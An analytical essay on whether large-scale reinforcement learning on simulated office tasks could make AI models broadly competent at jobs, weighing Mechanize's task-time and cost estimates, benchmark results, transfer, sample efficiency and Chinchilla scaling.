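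OpenAI returned to the project on this basis. In 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, whose computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2", The Decoder reported, citing an interview with Casey Chu, who worked on the agent. His colleague Issa Fulford said that a model must be able to complete tasks at a basic level before RL begins. Once the model could do so, OpenAI let it experiment with its tools on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines and graded only the outcome. Fulford said that this stage used a minuscule amount of data compared with pre-training.

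Chu also guessed that the training used something like 100,000 times as much computing power as the 2017 work. Without prior knowledge, that increase could be enough only for very short tasks. With 100,000 times as many attempts, the random agent's 3,000-year wait for a first success on the five-click form shrinks to about 12 days. But with ten clicks, the chance of success falls to 1 in 10²⁰, and the wait is still hundreds of millions of years. Most office tasks take far more than ten correct actions, so Karpathy seems right that the knowledge had to come first.

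### How well agents use computers now

OSWorld is a widely used test of how well an agent carries out tasks on a full desktop operating system. The original version gives credit only for full completion. In early 2025, the model described in OpenAI's *Computer using agent* scored 38.1%. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 was scoring 83.4%, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026).

The tasks are short, however, taking a person about two minutes each. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim, which requires it to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank website, deal with a new email that changes the task halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency in the records.

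Long tasks like this need two kinds of score. *RSIAgent* (2026) defines them for N tasks, where sᵢ is the agent's score on task i and runs from 0 to 1:

Partial credit = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that did 90% of every task would score 90 for partial credit and 0 for full completion. Partial credit helps measure progress, but an employer would often care more about full completion, because someone still has to find what is missing from a nearly finished expense claim.

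In the original *OSWorld 2.0* experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, the most of any model tested, and GPT-5.5 completed about 13%. With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. It had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the older test, which has shorter, two-minute tasks.

XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that the agents could usually operate the programs but failed because they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. The agents spent less than 7% of their steps and other resources on finding and fixing their own errors. But Dong, who divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, found that some models still made mistakes with clicks, so basic control may not be completely solved.

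Scores have risen since. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These are probably partial-credit scores, because if they measured full completion, GPT-5.6 Sol would have finished about five times as many tasks as GPT-5.5. They are therefore better compared with Claude Opus 4.8's partial-credit score of 54.8% than with its full-completion score of 20.6%. Even that comparison is rough, because evaluators don't all use the same tasks. *RSIAgent*, for example, covers only the 82 tasks that work offline.

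OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The company said the model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

The failure of Universe is weak evidence against Mechanize's plan, because Mechanize wants to give a wide range of tasks to models that already know a great deal. The success of today's agents is not strong evidence for the plan either, because developers added prior knowledge, computing power and better training tasks over the same years. The leading laboratories also rarely disclose which tasks they used, so a high score on an expense claim could come from practice on hundreds of varied office jobs or on expense claims alone.

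## How much task experience broad job competence would need

Mechanize's figure of very roughly 10,000 years of task-time comes from a short calculation based on a single model, DeepSeek-R1.

### Where the 10,000 years come from

Barnett and colleagues say that DeepSeek trained R1 on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. They assume a person would need five minutes for each, or 50,000 hours in total. That is about 5.7 years of nonstop work, which they round to six.

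They put the computing for this RL stage at about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a chip carries out. They then asked how many tasks a laboratory would need if it spent as much on RL as leading laboratories were spending on pre-training, which they took to be about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the computing per task stays the same, task-time grows in step with the budget:

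6 years × (6 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6 × 10²³) = 6,000 years

The estimate of about 10,000 years is intended only as a probable order of magnitude, because future training may use more or fewer attempts per task.

The figures of 6,000 and 10,000 years count continuous years of 8,760 hours. An employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so they equal about 26,000 and 44,000 working years. This affects a comparison by Barnett and colleagues, who liken the total to the effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V, each of which took around 10,000 years of human work by their estimate. Such estimates normally count working years. If these do, the training volume is closer to four of those projects than to one.

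Their other comparison, with OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, is why they expect something to happen at this scale. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person tens of thousands of years to write. It could pick up many tasks from a few examples, where earlier models had needed separate training for each. Barnett and colleagues hope that RL will produce a similar jump once the volume of practice is similar. The analogy may not hold, because an hour of typing and an hour of solving problems may teach a model very different amounts.

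### How far the figure can move

The calculation divides a computing budget by the computing that each hour of task-time uses:

T = C / c, where c = (n × e × L × f) / h

T is task-time in hours and C is the budget in FLOP. For one task, n is the number of attempts in a group, e is the number of times the laboratory reuses the task within the run, L is the length of an attempt in tokens, f is the FLOP per token, and h is the hours a person would need. For DeepSeek-R1, Mechanize's inputs give a value of about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per hour for c, the compute per hour of task-time.

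If c were ten times higher, the same budget would use up about 1,000 years of tasks instead of 10,000. That could easily happen, since either a model that needs ten times as much computing per token or attempts ten times as long would be enough. But the 6,000 years are based on a guess that each problem takes a person five minutes. If the problems take fifteen minutes, the figure would rise to about 17,000 years.

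The calculation also doesn't account for how hard accountancy or law is to learn. It gives only the number of tasks that a computing budget can cover. If a laboratory had ten times as much computing, the answer would rise to 100,000 years, even though the jobs would be no harder.

If the economy had 1,000 distinct occupations, 10,000 continuous years of experience would give each occupation 10 continuous years, or about 44 working years, which is roughly one full career. A person learns to close the monthly accounts well in a few years, so this would be plenty for a learner a tenth as efficient as a person. Today's models probably aren't that efficient, and Davidson allows 300 years of recordings per job. But many jobs share skills, and better sample efficiency would reduce the experience needed.

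In 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about companies that sell training data, an anonymous model-training team says that 10,000 to 100,000 sufficiently good items can bring a model to a fairly high level in some specialised fields. If 1,000 occupations had nothing in common, covering them all would take 10 million to 100 million items. The estimate is rough and "fairly high" is vague, but the figure does concern how much a model needs to learn.

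### A second calculation from the same company

Two months after their first estimate, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, worked out the computing cost of training on one task. They expected an attempt to run to about 500,000 tokens within a year. They assumed 64 attempts and a price of $15 per million tokens, which was what customers paid for output from xAI's model Grok 4:

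500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per task per run

At that rate, $1 billion of computing would use about 2.1 million tasks. A budget of that size is plausible. According to Epoch AI, final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's computing budget for research and development in 2024. Barber and Denain note that projections for 2026 put that budget at around $19 billion. The same share would be $1.8 billion.

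Each of the 2.1 million tasks would have to contain about 42 hours of human work, roughly a working week, for the total to reach 10,000 continuous years. If the average task took a person one hour, the total would be only about 240 years. Mechanize's two calculations are therefore consistent only if most of the tasks are very long, but the first was based on mathematics problems that took five minutes.

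The $480 figure is uncertain. Erdil and colleagues attribute the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's report gives 16 per question, which would reduce the cost to $120. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that the computing for a hard software task costs anywhere from $10 to $1,000. He later added in the comments that laboratories also train on many smaller tasks, and that the prices customers pay can easily be three times the cost of the computing. At $10 to $1,000 per task, $1 billion would cover between 1 million and 100 million tasks.

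### What the tasks would cost to make

At the usual $200–$2,000 per task, the cost of Mechanize's volume depends heavily on how much human work each task contains. (Barber and Denain's interviewees also knew of a few especially complex software tasks that cost $20,000.)

| Human time per task | Tasks in 10,000 continuous years | Cost at $200 each | Cost at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88 million | $17.5 billion | $175 billion |
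| 8 hours | 11 million | $2.2 billion | $22 billion |
| 40 hours | 2.2 million | $440 million | $4.4 billion |

A week-long task is harder to write and check than an hour-long one, so $440 million is probably too low. But a few billion dollars could be enough if suppliers learned to make long tasks at close to today's prices.

The simulated software is a small part of the total cost. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, 2026) reported that a copy of a simple website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. That comes to several million dollars, and the copies can be reused for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. A thousand copies at that price would cost $300 million.

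Raw records of work are cheaper still. Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that SimpleClosure, which winds up failed startups, arranged nearly 100 sales of their internal data in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 per company. 虎嗅 reports that one Chinese buyer, Humanlaya, looks for bankrupt firms that had about 100 people at their peak. If such a firm stayed that size for three years, its messages and files would cover about 300 working years. Data from about 150 such firms would match Mechanize's 44,000 working years and, at SimpleClosure's prices, cost at most $15 million.

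The main expense is turning old messages and files into tasks that a grader can score fairly. In programming, software can do much of this because code can come with tests, which old company accounts lack. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed code changes from public repositories. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before it and passed after it, and if it met certain other conditions. That left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original number.

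People have to do the conversion where software can't. If each environment contained one task and took one engineer-week to build, which is Mechanize's pace, 2 million tasks would occupy about 40,000 engineers for a year. Barber and Denain heard that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. One researcher asked how a lab could be sure that contractors weren't using a language model to write the tasks.

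Will DePue, an AI researcher, wrote in 2026 that the speed of automation would be "directly rate-limited by our ability to collect data about it", and he wants AI developers to gather far more of the data that firms keep private. One reader objected that most large companies would probably accept only contracts under which the AI developer keeps none of their data. Another, who talks to companies trying to adopt Anthropic's Claude, said they could "hardly describe their workflows". Paying firms for data seems less likely to overcome the second objection, because a firm can't sell a description it doesn't have.

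### What laboratories pay now

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task, at least for their flagship models. They reasoned that a cheap task wastes the expensive computing spent on it. In their experience, attempts then averaged about 100,000 tokens, so one run on a task cost $96 in computing. They assumed that a laboratory would use each task five times across its research and production runs, for a total of $480, and concluded that paying much less than $500 for a task made little sense. If attempts were five times as long a year later, the same calculation would give $2,400.

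The prices published since then are mostly lower. Barber and Denain's usual range, from early 2026, goes up to $2,000. In November 2026, 虎嗅 reported Chinese prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for workplace data that shows the full process. The Chinese prices are for records that may come without a grader, though, and the American figures date from several months before the deadline. Two founders also told Barber and Denain that a task sold to only one laboratory costs 4 to 5 times as much, so a $600 task would cost $2,400 to $3,000. Some laboratories are therefore probably paying a few thousand dollars for some tasks, as Mechanize predicted, while the typical task costs less.

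This is close to what Greenblatt expected. He agreed with Mechanize about the direction but thought Mechanize overstated spending on the average environment by "maybe 10x or more". He expected laboratories to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL computing, because an existing industry can supply more computing but no equivalent industry supplies good tasks. Mechanize also sells environments, so it would gain from higher prices.

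Estimates of total spending vary. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Wing VC, an investment firm, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected that to grow three to five times into 2026. Even the high end of that projection is well under $1 billion. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, OpenAI internally forecast spending $500 million on training data for the year and expected the cost to fall later.

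The suppliers' sales suggest a higher figure. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write and grade tasks, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, citing The Information. Its June sales were equivalent to $2 billion a year. Some of this money pays for evaluating models rather than training them, but the suppliers are moving towards simulated work. In July Mercor announced it was buying Deeptune, the startup that simulates the daily work of accountants. In February an executive at Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

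These data costs are still small compared with spending on computing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so $500 million for data would be 1% of that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that computing serves customers, so data costs are larger relative to training than these figures suggest. Even so, the largest laboratories could afford several billion dollars' worth of tasks if they were confident the tasks would work.

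Mercor estimates that leading laboratories have so far met only 2–5% of their overall need for data, according to 虎嗅. Taken literally, this means they need 20 to 50 times as much as they have. Mercor stands to sell them that data, so the estimate deserves little weight without an account of how the company reached it.

### Whether more practice keeps paying off

Several laboratories were far below Mechanize's scale when Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026. Google had probably used less than 5% as much computing for Gemini 2.5 Pro's post-training (everything after pre-training, including RL) as for its pre-training. The figure for Alibaba's Qwen team was around 5%. DeepSeek had used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for its V3.2 model. Even if each task took a person a full working day, they would add up to only about 23 years of round-the-clock work.

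OpenAI's results are the best evidence that RL on a larger scale improves models. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. But OpenAI also used more compute, bought more tasks and improved its methods over that period, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from the number of tasks.

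Greenblatt argued against expecting better environments to cause a sudden jump in progress. He thought laboratories had been improving their environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and that this already explained part of the progress people had seen. Each improvement feels like a breakthrough to the people making it, but the overall trend consists of many such improvements, and progress would slow without them. He still expected environment quality to matter a great deal, because it would keep progress on trend.

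Greenblatt's argument is a useful check on enthusiasm, but it assumes the trend will continue. One reader pointed out that his preferred trend line was noisy and covered only about two years. The argument also doesn't quite address Mechanize's claim that something new happens once practice becomes varied enough. GPT-3 would have been hard to predict from the previous two years of language models, and Greenblatt himself lists the scaling-up of pre-training as a possible break in the trend.

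There is also a mathematical reason to expect models to learn less per unit of computing as tasks get longer. When a grader only passes or fails an attempt, the result provides at most one bit of information, regardless of the attempt's length. If the model passes 2% of the time, the average is about 0.14 bits, so 64 attempts provide about 9 bits. At 500,000 tokens per attempt, the model writes 32 million tokens to get them. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. Partial credit from rubrics helps, and a few bits about which approach succeeds may be more useful than many bits about which word comes next. But a laboratory that moves from five-minute problems to week-long projects should expect to use far more computing for each thing the model learns.

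Evidence from recent models is mixed on how much RL adds compared with simple imitation. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that most of the gains in Mistral Large 4 came from RL, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more from supervised fine-tuning. The article suggests that Chinese developers may gain more from imitation because they have stronger American models to copy. If so, a company that is behind can get some of the benefit of practice by imitating stronger models instead of doing the practice itself, but a leading company can imitate only human experts.

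According to 虎嗅, Chinese developers now test the data they buy with ablations, training a model with and without a batch to see whether it makes a difference, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. The results stay private. 虎嗅 also reports that a supplier can rarely sell a laboratory the same material twice, so after covering one branch of law it has to move to another. The number of branches a laboratory must buy depends on how far training on one improves performance on the others. Chetan Rane, Scale's head of product for RL environments, told Kantrowitz that some generalisation does happen, "but there are fundamental limitations".

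## How far training on some tasks carries over to others

Transfer means improving at tasks the learner has not practised, and sample efficiency means needing little data to learn. A learner can be good at transfer without being sample-efficient. Suppose one trainee learns to do the monthly accounting close correctly after 5 attempts and another after 50. The quicker trainee has better sample efficiency. If both then prepare a payroll for the first time, and the slower trainee manages it while the quicker one has to start from nothing, the slower trainee has better transfer.

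Transfer and sample efficiency both affect how much practice a laboratory has to supply. The low estimate is 10 million examples, or 10,000 for each of 1,000 occupations. It would fall to 500,000 if practice at 50 occupations were enough for all the rest. A model with no transfer that could learn each job from 100 examples would need only 100,000. Davidson treats the two as one problem in the Forethought essay, because a model that lacks either will be weak wherever data is scarce. The difference still matters to a laboratory deciding what data to buy, because good transfer would let it skip most jobs, while good sample efficiency alone would still require a little data from every job.

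### What laboratories' spending suggests

Patel thinks that today's models generalise poorly. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he cited as part of his evidence the environments that laboratories buy from other companies to teach AI models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might one day need at work. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that general AI is not close if they won't.

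Patel considers two replies. The first is that AI laboratories need the training only to build an AI researcher, which will then discover how to learn efficiently. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for half a century. He also notes that automating AI research does not require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides. The second reply is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having the model learn it again for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers but thinks most jobs depend on details of one workplace. His example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel answers that building a separate training process for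 the way one laboratory prepares its slides would not be worth the cost.

The spending shows that transfer is imperfect, since a model that already used Excel well would not need training in it, but it is weaker evidence of how imperfect. A company with paying customers might buy Excel tasks just to make a fairly good model more reliable. And a laboratory that expected varied practice to produce general skill would buy much the same mix of environments as one that expected no transfer. Patel more or less grants this in a later essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he describes the laboratories as betting that millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of varied environments, will produce general problem-solving ability. He writes that it is an open empirical question whether the bet will succeed.

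### People and models compared

Patel argued more broadly in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that most of models' progress over the past few years has come from more and better data. He doubts that they have become much more sample-efficient. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is 50,000 times as much at 10 trillion tokens, and a million times as much at 200 trillion. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than she has, even counting everything she took in during her first 16 years.

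One common objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training. Patel answers that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes, so the genome has no room for a trained network. Another objection is that children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. He accepts that counting this input might raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but points out that people who are blind or deaf from birth have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

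Patel writes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but a pre-trained model does. This is his most relevant comparison for job training, because laboratories start with a pre-trained model, and how much teaching it needs determines how many tasks they have to buy. It is also the comparison with the least evidence. Patel infers it from the number of experts that data companies hire for each skill, but a laboratory might hire 100 lawyers because it wants 100 kinds of legal work, or wants the work done quickly.

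The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of these comparisons are unfair because they compare a person who has years of experience with a network that starts with none. It cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could not recognise things like ladders and monsters. People's completion times rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Most of these changes had little effect on an RL agent playing a smaller version of the game, because it had no prior knowledge of such objects to rely on. The post also estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as a leading model's training text contains.

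Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, objected in the comments that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and computer games and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argued, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. A reply defending the post gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of real driving. Two continuous years is roughly 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times the 30 hours a teenager gets. The post's argument probably explains away the most extreme ratios, but a large gap remains even in its optimistic case.

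Children might also learn more from less data because they choose what to look at and ask about. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern grants that ideal exploration could in theory explain the whole gap, but he doubts that it does, because the things children choose to explore don't seem especially informative.

### The Chinchilla argument

Perhaps the models are just too small. Patel gives the human brain about 100 trillion synapses and leading models about 5 trillion parameters (another word for weights). Larger models need less data to reach the same level, so a model the size of a brain might learn as efficiently as one. Patel thinks a well-known formula rules this out. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that presented a model called Chinchilla:

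L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. Because the terms are separate, enlarging the model shrinks the second term but not the third.

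Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original team's fitting software had stopped too early, and they estimated the constants again. (Three of the four authors later founded Mechanize.) They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives:

L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

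An infinitely large model would have no second term, so its third term could rise to 0.081 + 0.075, or about 0.157 before rounding, for the same loss. Reaching that loss would take about 190 billion tokens, fewer than the finite model needs by a factor of about 7.

The same thing holds for any model that divides its computing optimally between size and data. Computing is roughly proportional to N × D, and with a fixed budget the loss is lowest when the second term is β/α times the third, as the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) implies. The saving from infinite size is then:

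(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This comes to about 7.1 with the corrected constants and 8.5 with the original ones. Patel rounds it to 10, compares it with a gap of thousands to millions, and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

The arithmetic is right, but the starting point is doubtful. Developers now train their models on far more data than the formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts the excess at up to 100 times. Most of such a model's avoidable loss comes from its size, so enlarging it saves much more data:

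| Starting model | Data saved with 20 times the parameters | Data saved with infinite parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal division of computing | about 4 times | about 7 times |
| 100 times the optimal data for its size | about 70 times | about 180 times |

These figures use the corrected constants, and the twentyfold increase in parameters is from 5 trillion to 100 trillion. If people need 50,000 to a million times less language than a model, a 180-fold saving still leaves a gap of roughly 300 to 5,500 times. Patel's conclusion therefore still holds, but by a smaller margin than his factor of 10 suggests.

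The formula may also be less reliable this far from the data behind it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computing power widens between the models used to fit it and the models it predicts, and for an infinite model that gap is infinite. In a comment on *Scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized*, Gwern argued that Chinchilla describes only how to use computing power efficiently with one way of training. Other methods, such as passing over the same data several times or combining several models, can improve sample efficiency by about ten times, he wrote. The LessWrong post on the sample efficiency gap also reports that training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. In another experiment it describes, a model wrote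 new documents related to its existing ones, and training on these gave up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text.

Loss is also an odd measure for comparing models with people, because people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, as one reader of Patel's essay pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. Another reader thought that a model might become far better at learning new tasks once its loss fell below some threshold. That is possible but hasn't been shown. The Chinchilla argument is fairly good evidence that size alone won't close the gap, but it doesn't rule out closing it with better training methods.

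### Learning within a session

Models look much more efficient when they learn from material in their context. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. A leading model can often pick up an invented notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once.

Patel gives a technical reason for the difference in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job. Meta trained its open model Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, so its weights hold about 0.075 bits per training token. When it reads a document, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, which is 35 million times as much. The model can therefore use the details of something it has just read, but its memory use grows with the length of the text.

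If in-context learning became good enough, poor sample efficiency in training might not matter much. A laboratory would pay for the inefficient training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Patel accepts this economic point for common office tasks. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, went further in his reply to the June essay, comparing the obsession with sample efficiency to a career spent fixing weaknesses instead of building on strengths. Patel answered that current methods are clearly valuable, but that the differences between AI and people show which problems remain before AI is fully general.

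But this route also depends on transfer, because RL teaches a model how to work through a problem within a session, and that skill has to carry over to jobs unlike the training tasks. Amodei told Patel that a model may get worse if it trains on short contexts and then has to handle long ones, which Patel took as a bad sign. If practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, he asks, how would office tasks prepare it to build a business? He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was explaining a specific weakness with long inputs, so it is thin evidence about jobs in general. A model also loses what it learned in a session unless something writes it back into the weights, which is the problem of learning after deployment.

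### What experiments have found

Mechanize's founders expect more varied environments to fix the narrowness of today's reinforcement learning. Experiments can test parts of this idea, although none involves anywhere near the 10,000 years of practice they have in mind.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science, coding, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere. The team then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using either RL or supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. The gains from RL carried over well to other subjects, but the fine-tuned model often lost some of its general ability. Some of the poor transfer attributed to RL may therefore come from imitating worked solutions. This favours Mechanize's approach over that of laboratories that rely heavily on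 expert trajectories.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that how far training carries over also depends on the subject. They assembled 92,000 checkable examples in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved at the first three even when RL used examples from other subjects, but made meaningful gains in the last three only when they practised those directly. The researchers attribute this to pre-training, which had already covered mathematics, code and science well. If the same is true of jobs, RL on other tasks will help least with work that people rarely write about in public, which is most office work. But these were short problems with definite answers, so the results are weak evidence about longer tasks such as a week of accounting.

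There is less evidence about office work. After training on simulated customer support, GLM 4.6 improved on new tasks in the same business. That is useful transfer within one job, but it doesn't show whether the model also got better at other jobs, such as processing insurance claims. The *Sonic* experiments had the same limit, since the test levels came from the same games as the training levels.

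A 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, which the LessWrong post describes, suggests that practice can be useful without resembling the final job at all. A model first learned to predict patterns on a grid. Each pattern followed a different hidden rule, which the model had to work out from what came before. The model then trained on ordinary text, mathematics or code, and learned up to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch. About 160 million tokens of grid patterns gave a better start than 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the team reset the part of the network that relates different pieces of the input to each other, so the model had probably learned something general about finding rules. But the experiment only concerned pre-training, and the benefit was small compared with the gaps at issue in this debate.

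More variety doesn't always help, either. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared several public collections of training text. One of them, the Pile, draws on 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. Models trained on it did worse on a set of mostly multiple-choice questions than models trained on web pages popular with Reddit users. The Dwarkesh Podcast team suspects that patents and parliamentary debates taught the models little that helped with questions in everyday English. The models were very small, and the team expects the Pile to produce better models at larger scales because it contains far more text.

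### Trained networks and learning algorithms

Davidson accepts that trained networks transfer badly, but thinks the relevant question is whether learning algorithms transfer. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, used to learn chess by playing against itself could also learn Go. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, a physicist can't practise medicine but has a brain that could have learned it. So if AI researchers in a data centre invent a much more sample-efficient learning algorithm, Davidson expects it to work on jobs they never tested it on.

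He also proposes a test: researchers could develop the algorithm on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and awkward government IT systems. If it can handle differences that large, it should also be able to manage the further step to real jobs. He notes that evolution produced a brain capable of string theory without any such tests.

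The distinction is sound, but the examples prove less than they seem to. AlphaZero used the same algorithm for chess and Go, yet had to practice each game afresh. By Byrnes's figure, it trained on 40 million games of self-play, which it could generate easily because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly. The Transformer likewise needed large collections of images to work well on them. The examples may also be partly selected, since people remember algorithms that worked everywhere better than those that worked on a single problem. Davidson needs an algorithm whose *efficiency* transfers, and the human brain is the only example he gives.

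EfficientZero V2, a distant relative of AlphaZero, is some evidence that engineers can make progress here. It learns a model of a game and practises inside it. After the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was above the human baseline, according to the LessWrong post. But every deep RL system in the comparison scored below the human baseline on 9 of the games, mostly those that require patient exploration before any reward appears. Byrnes objects to counting only the two hours, because the simulated practice is also practice. The objection matters less for Davidson's purpose, since simulated practice requires computing, not access to anyone's workplace. However, the system must model the job accurately, and a workplace is much harder to model than an Atari game.

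### How much past progress came from better data

Davidson's forecast assumes that researchers can keep finding better ways for models to learn. Estimates of past "algorithmic progress" seem to support him, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen severalfold each year. But Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of this came from better data. He noted that Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, although the two are built and trained in nearly the same way. He credited the difference almost entirely to data aimed at the skills that developers test. He took the need for so much expert effort on data as a sign that models still lack the core ability to learn, and so expected general AI somewhat later.

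Millidge said that he was arguing from experience without detailed evidence, and suggested an experiment to settle the question. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a very similar experiment. It took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Newer data reduced the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new recipe did not need new data to be useful.

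The largest of these training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 60 million times less than Mechanize's figure for pre-training at leading laboratories. This small scale probably makes recipes look less important than they are. The Dwarkesh Podcast team points out that much research on models has gone into making very large training runs possible, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit. It also thinks careful filtering matters more for small models because they have less capacity to spare for bad data.

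MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a rival explanation: most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as training grows. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example from that research. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than the LSTM, an older network design, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times less. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, thinks both explanations are partly right but neither fully accounts for the numbers. He notes that ability kept improving in the year before he wrote, though computing for training had not grown much, which he thinks better data explains more easily.

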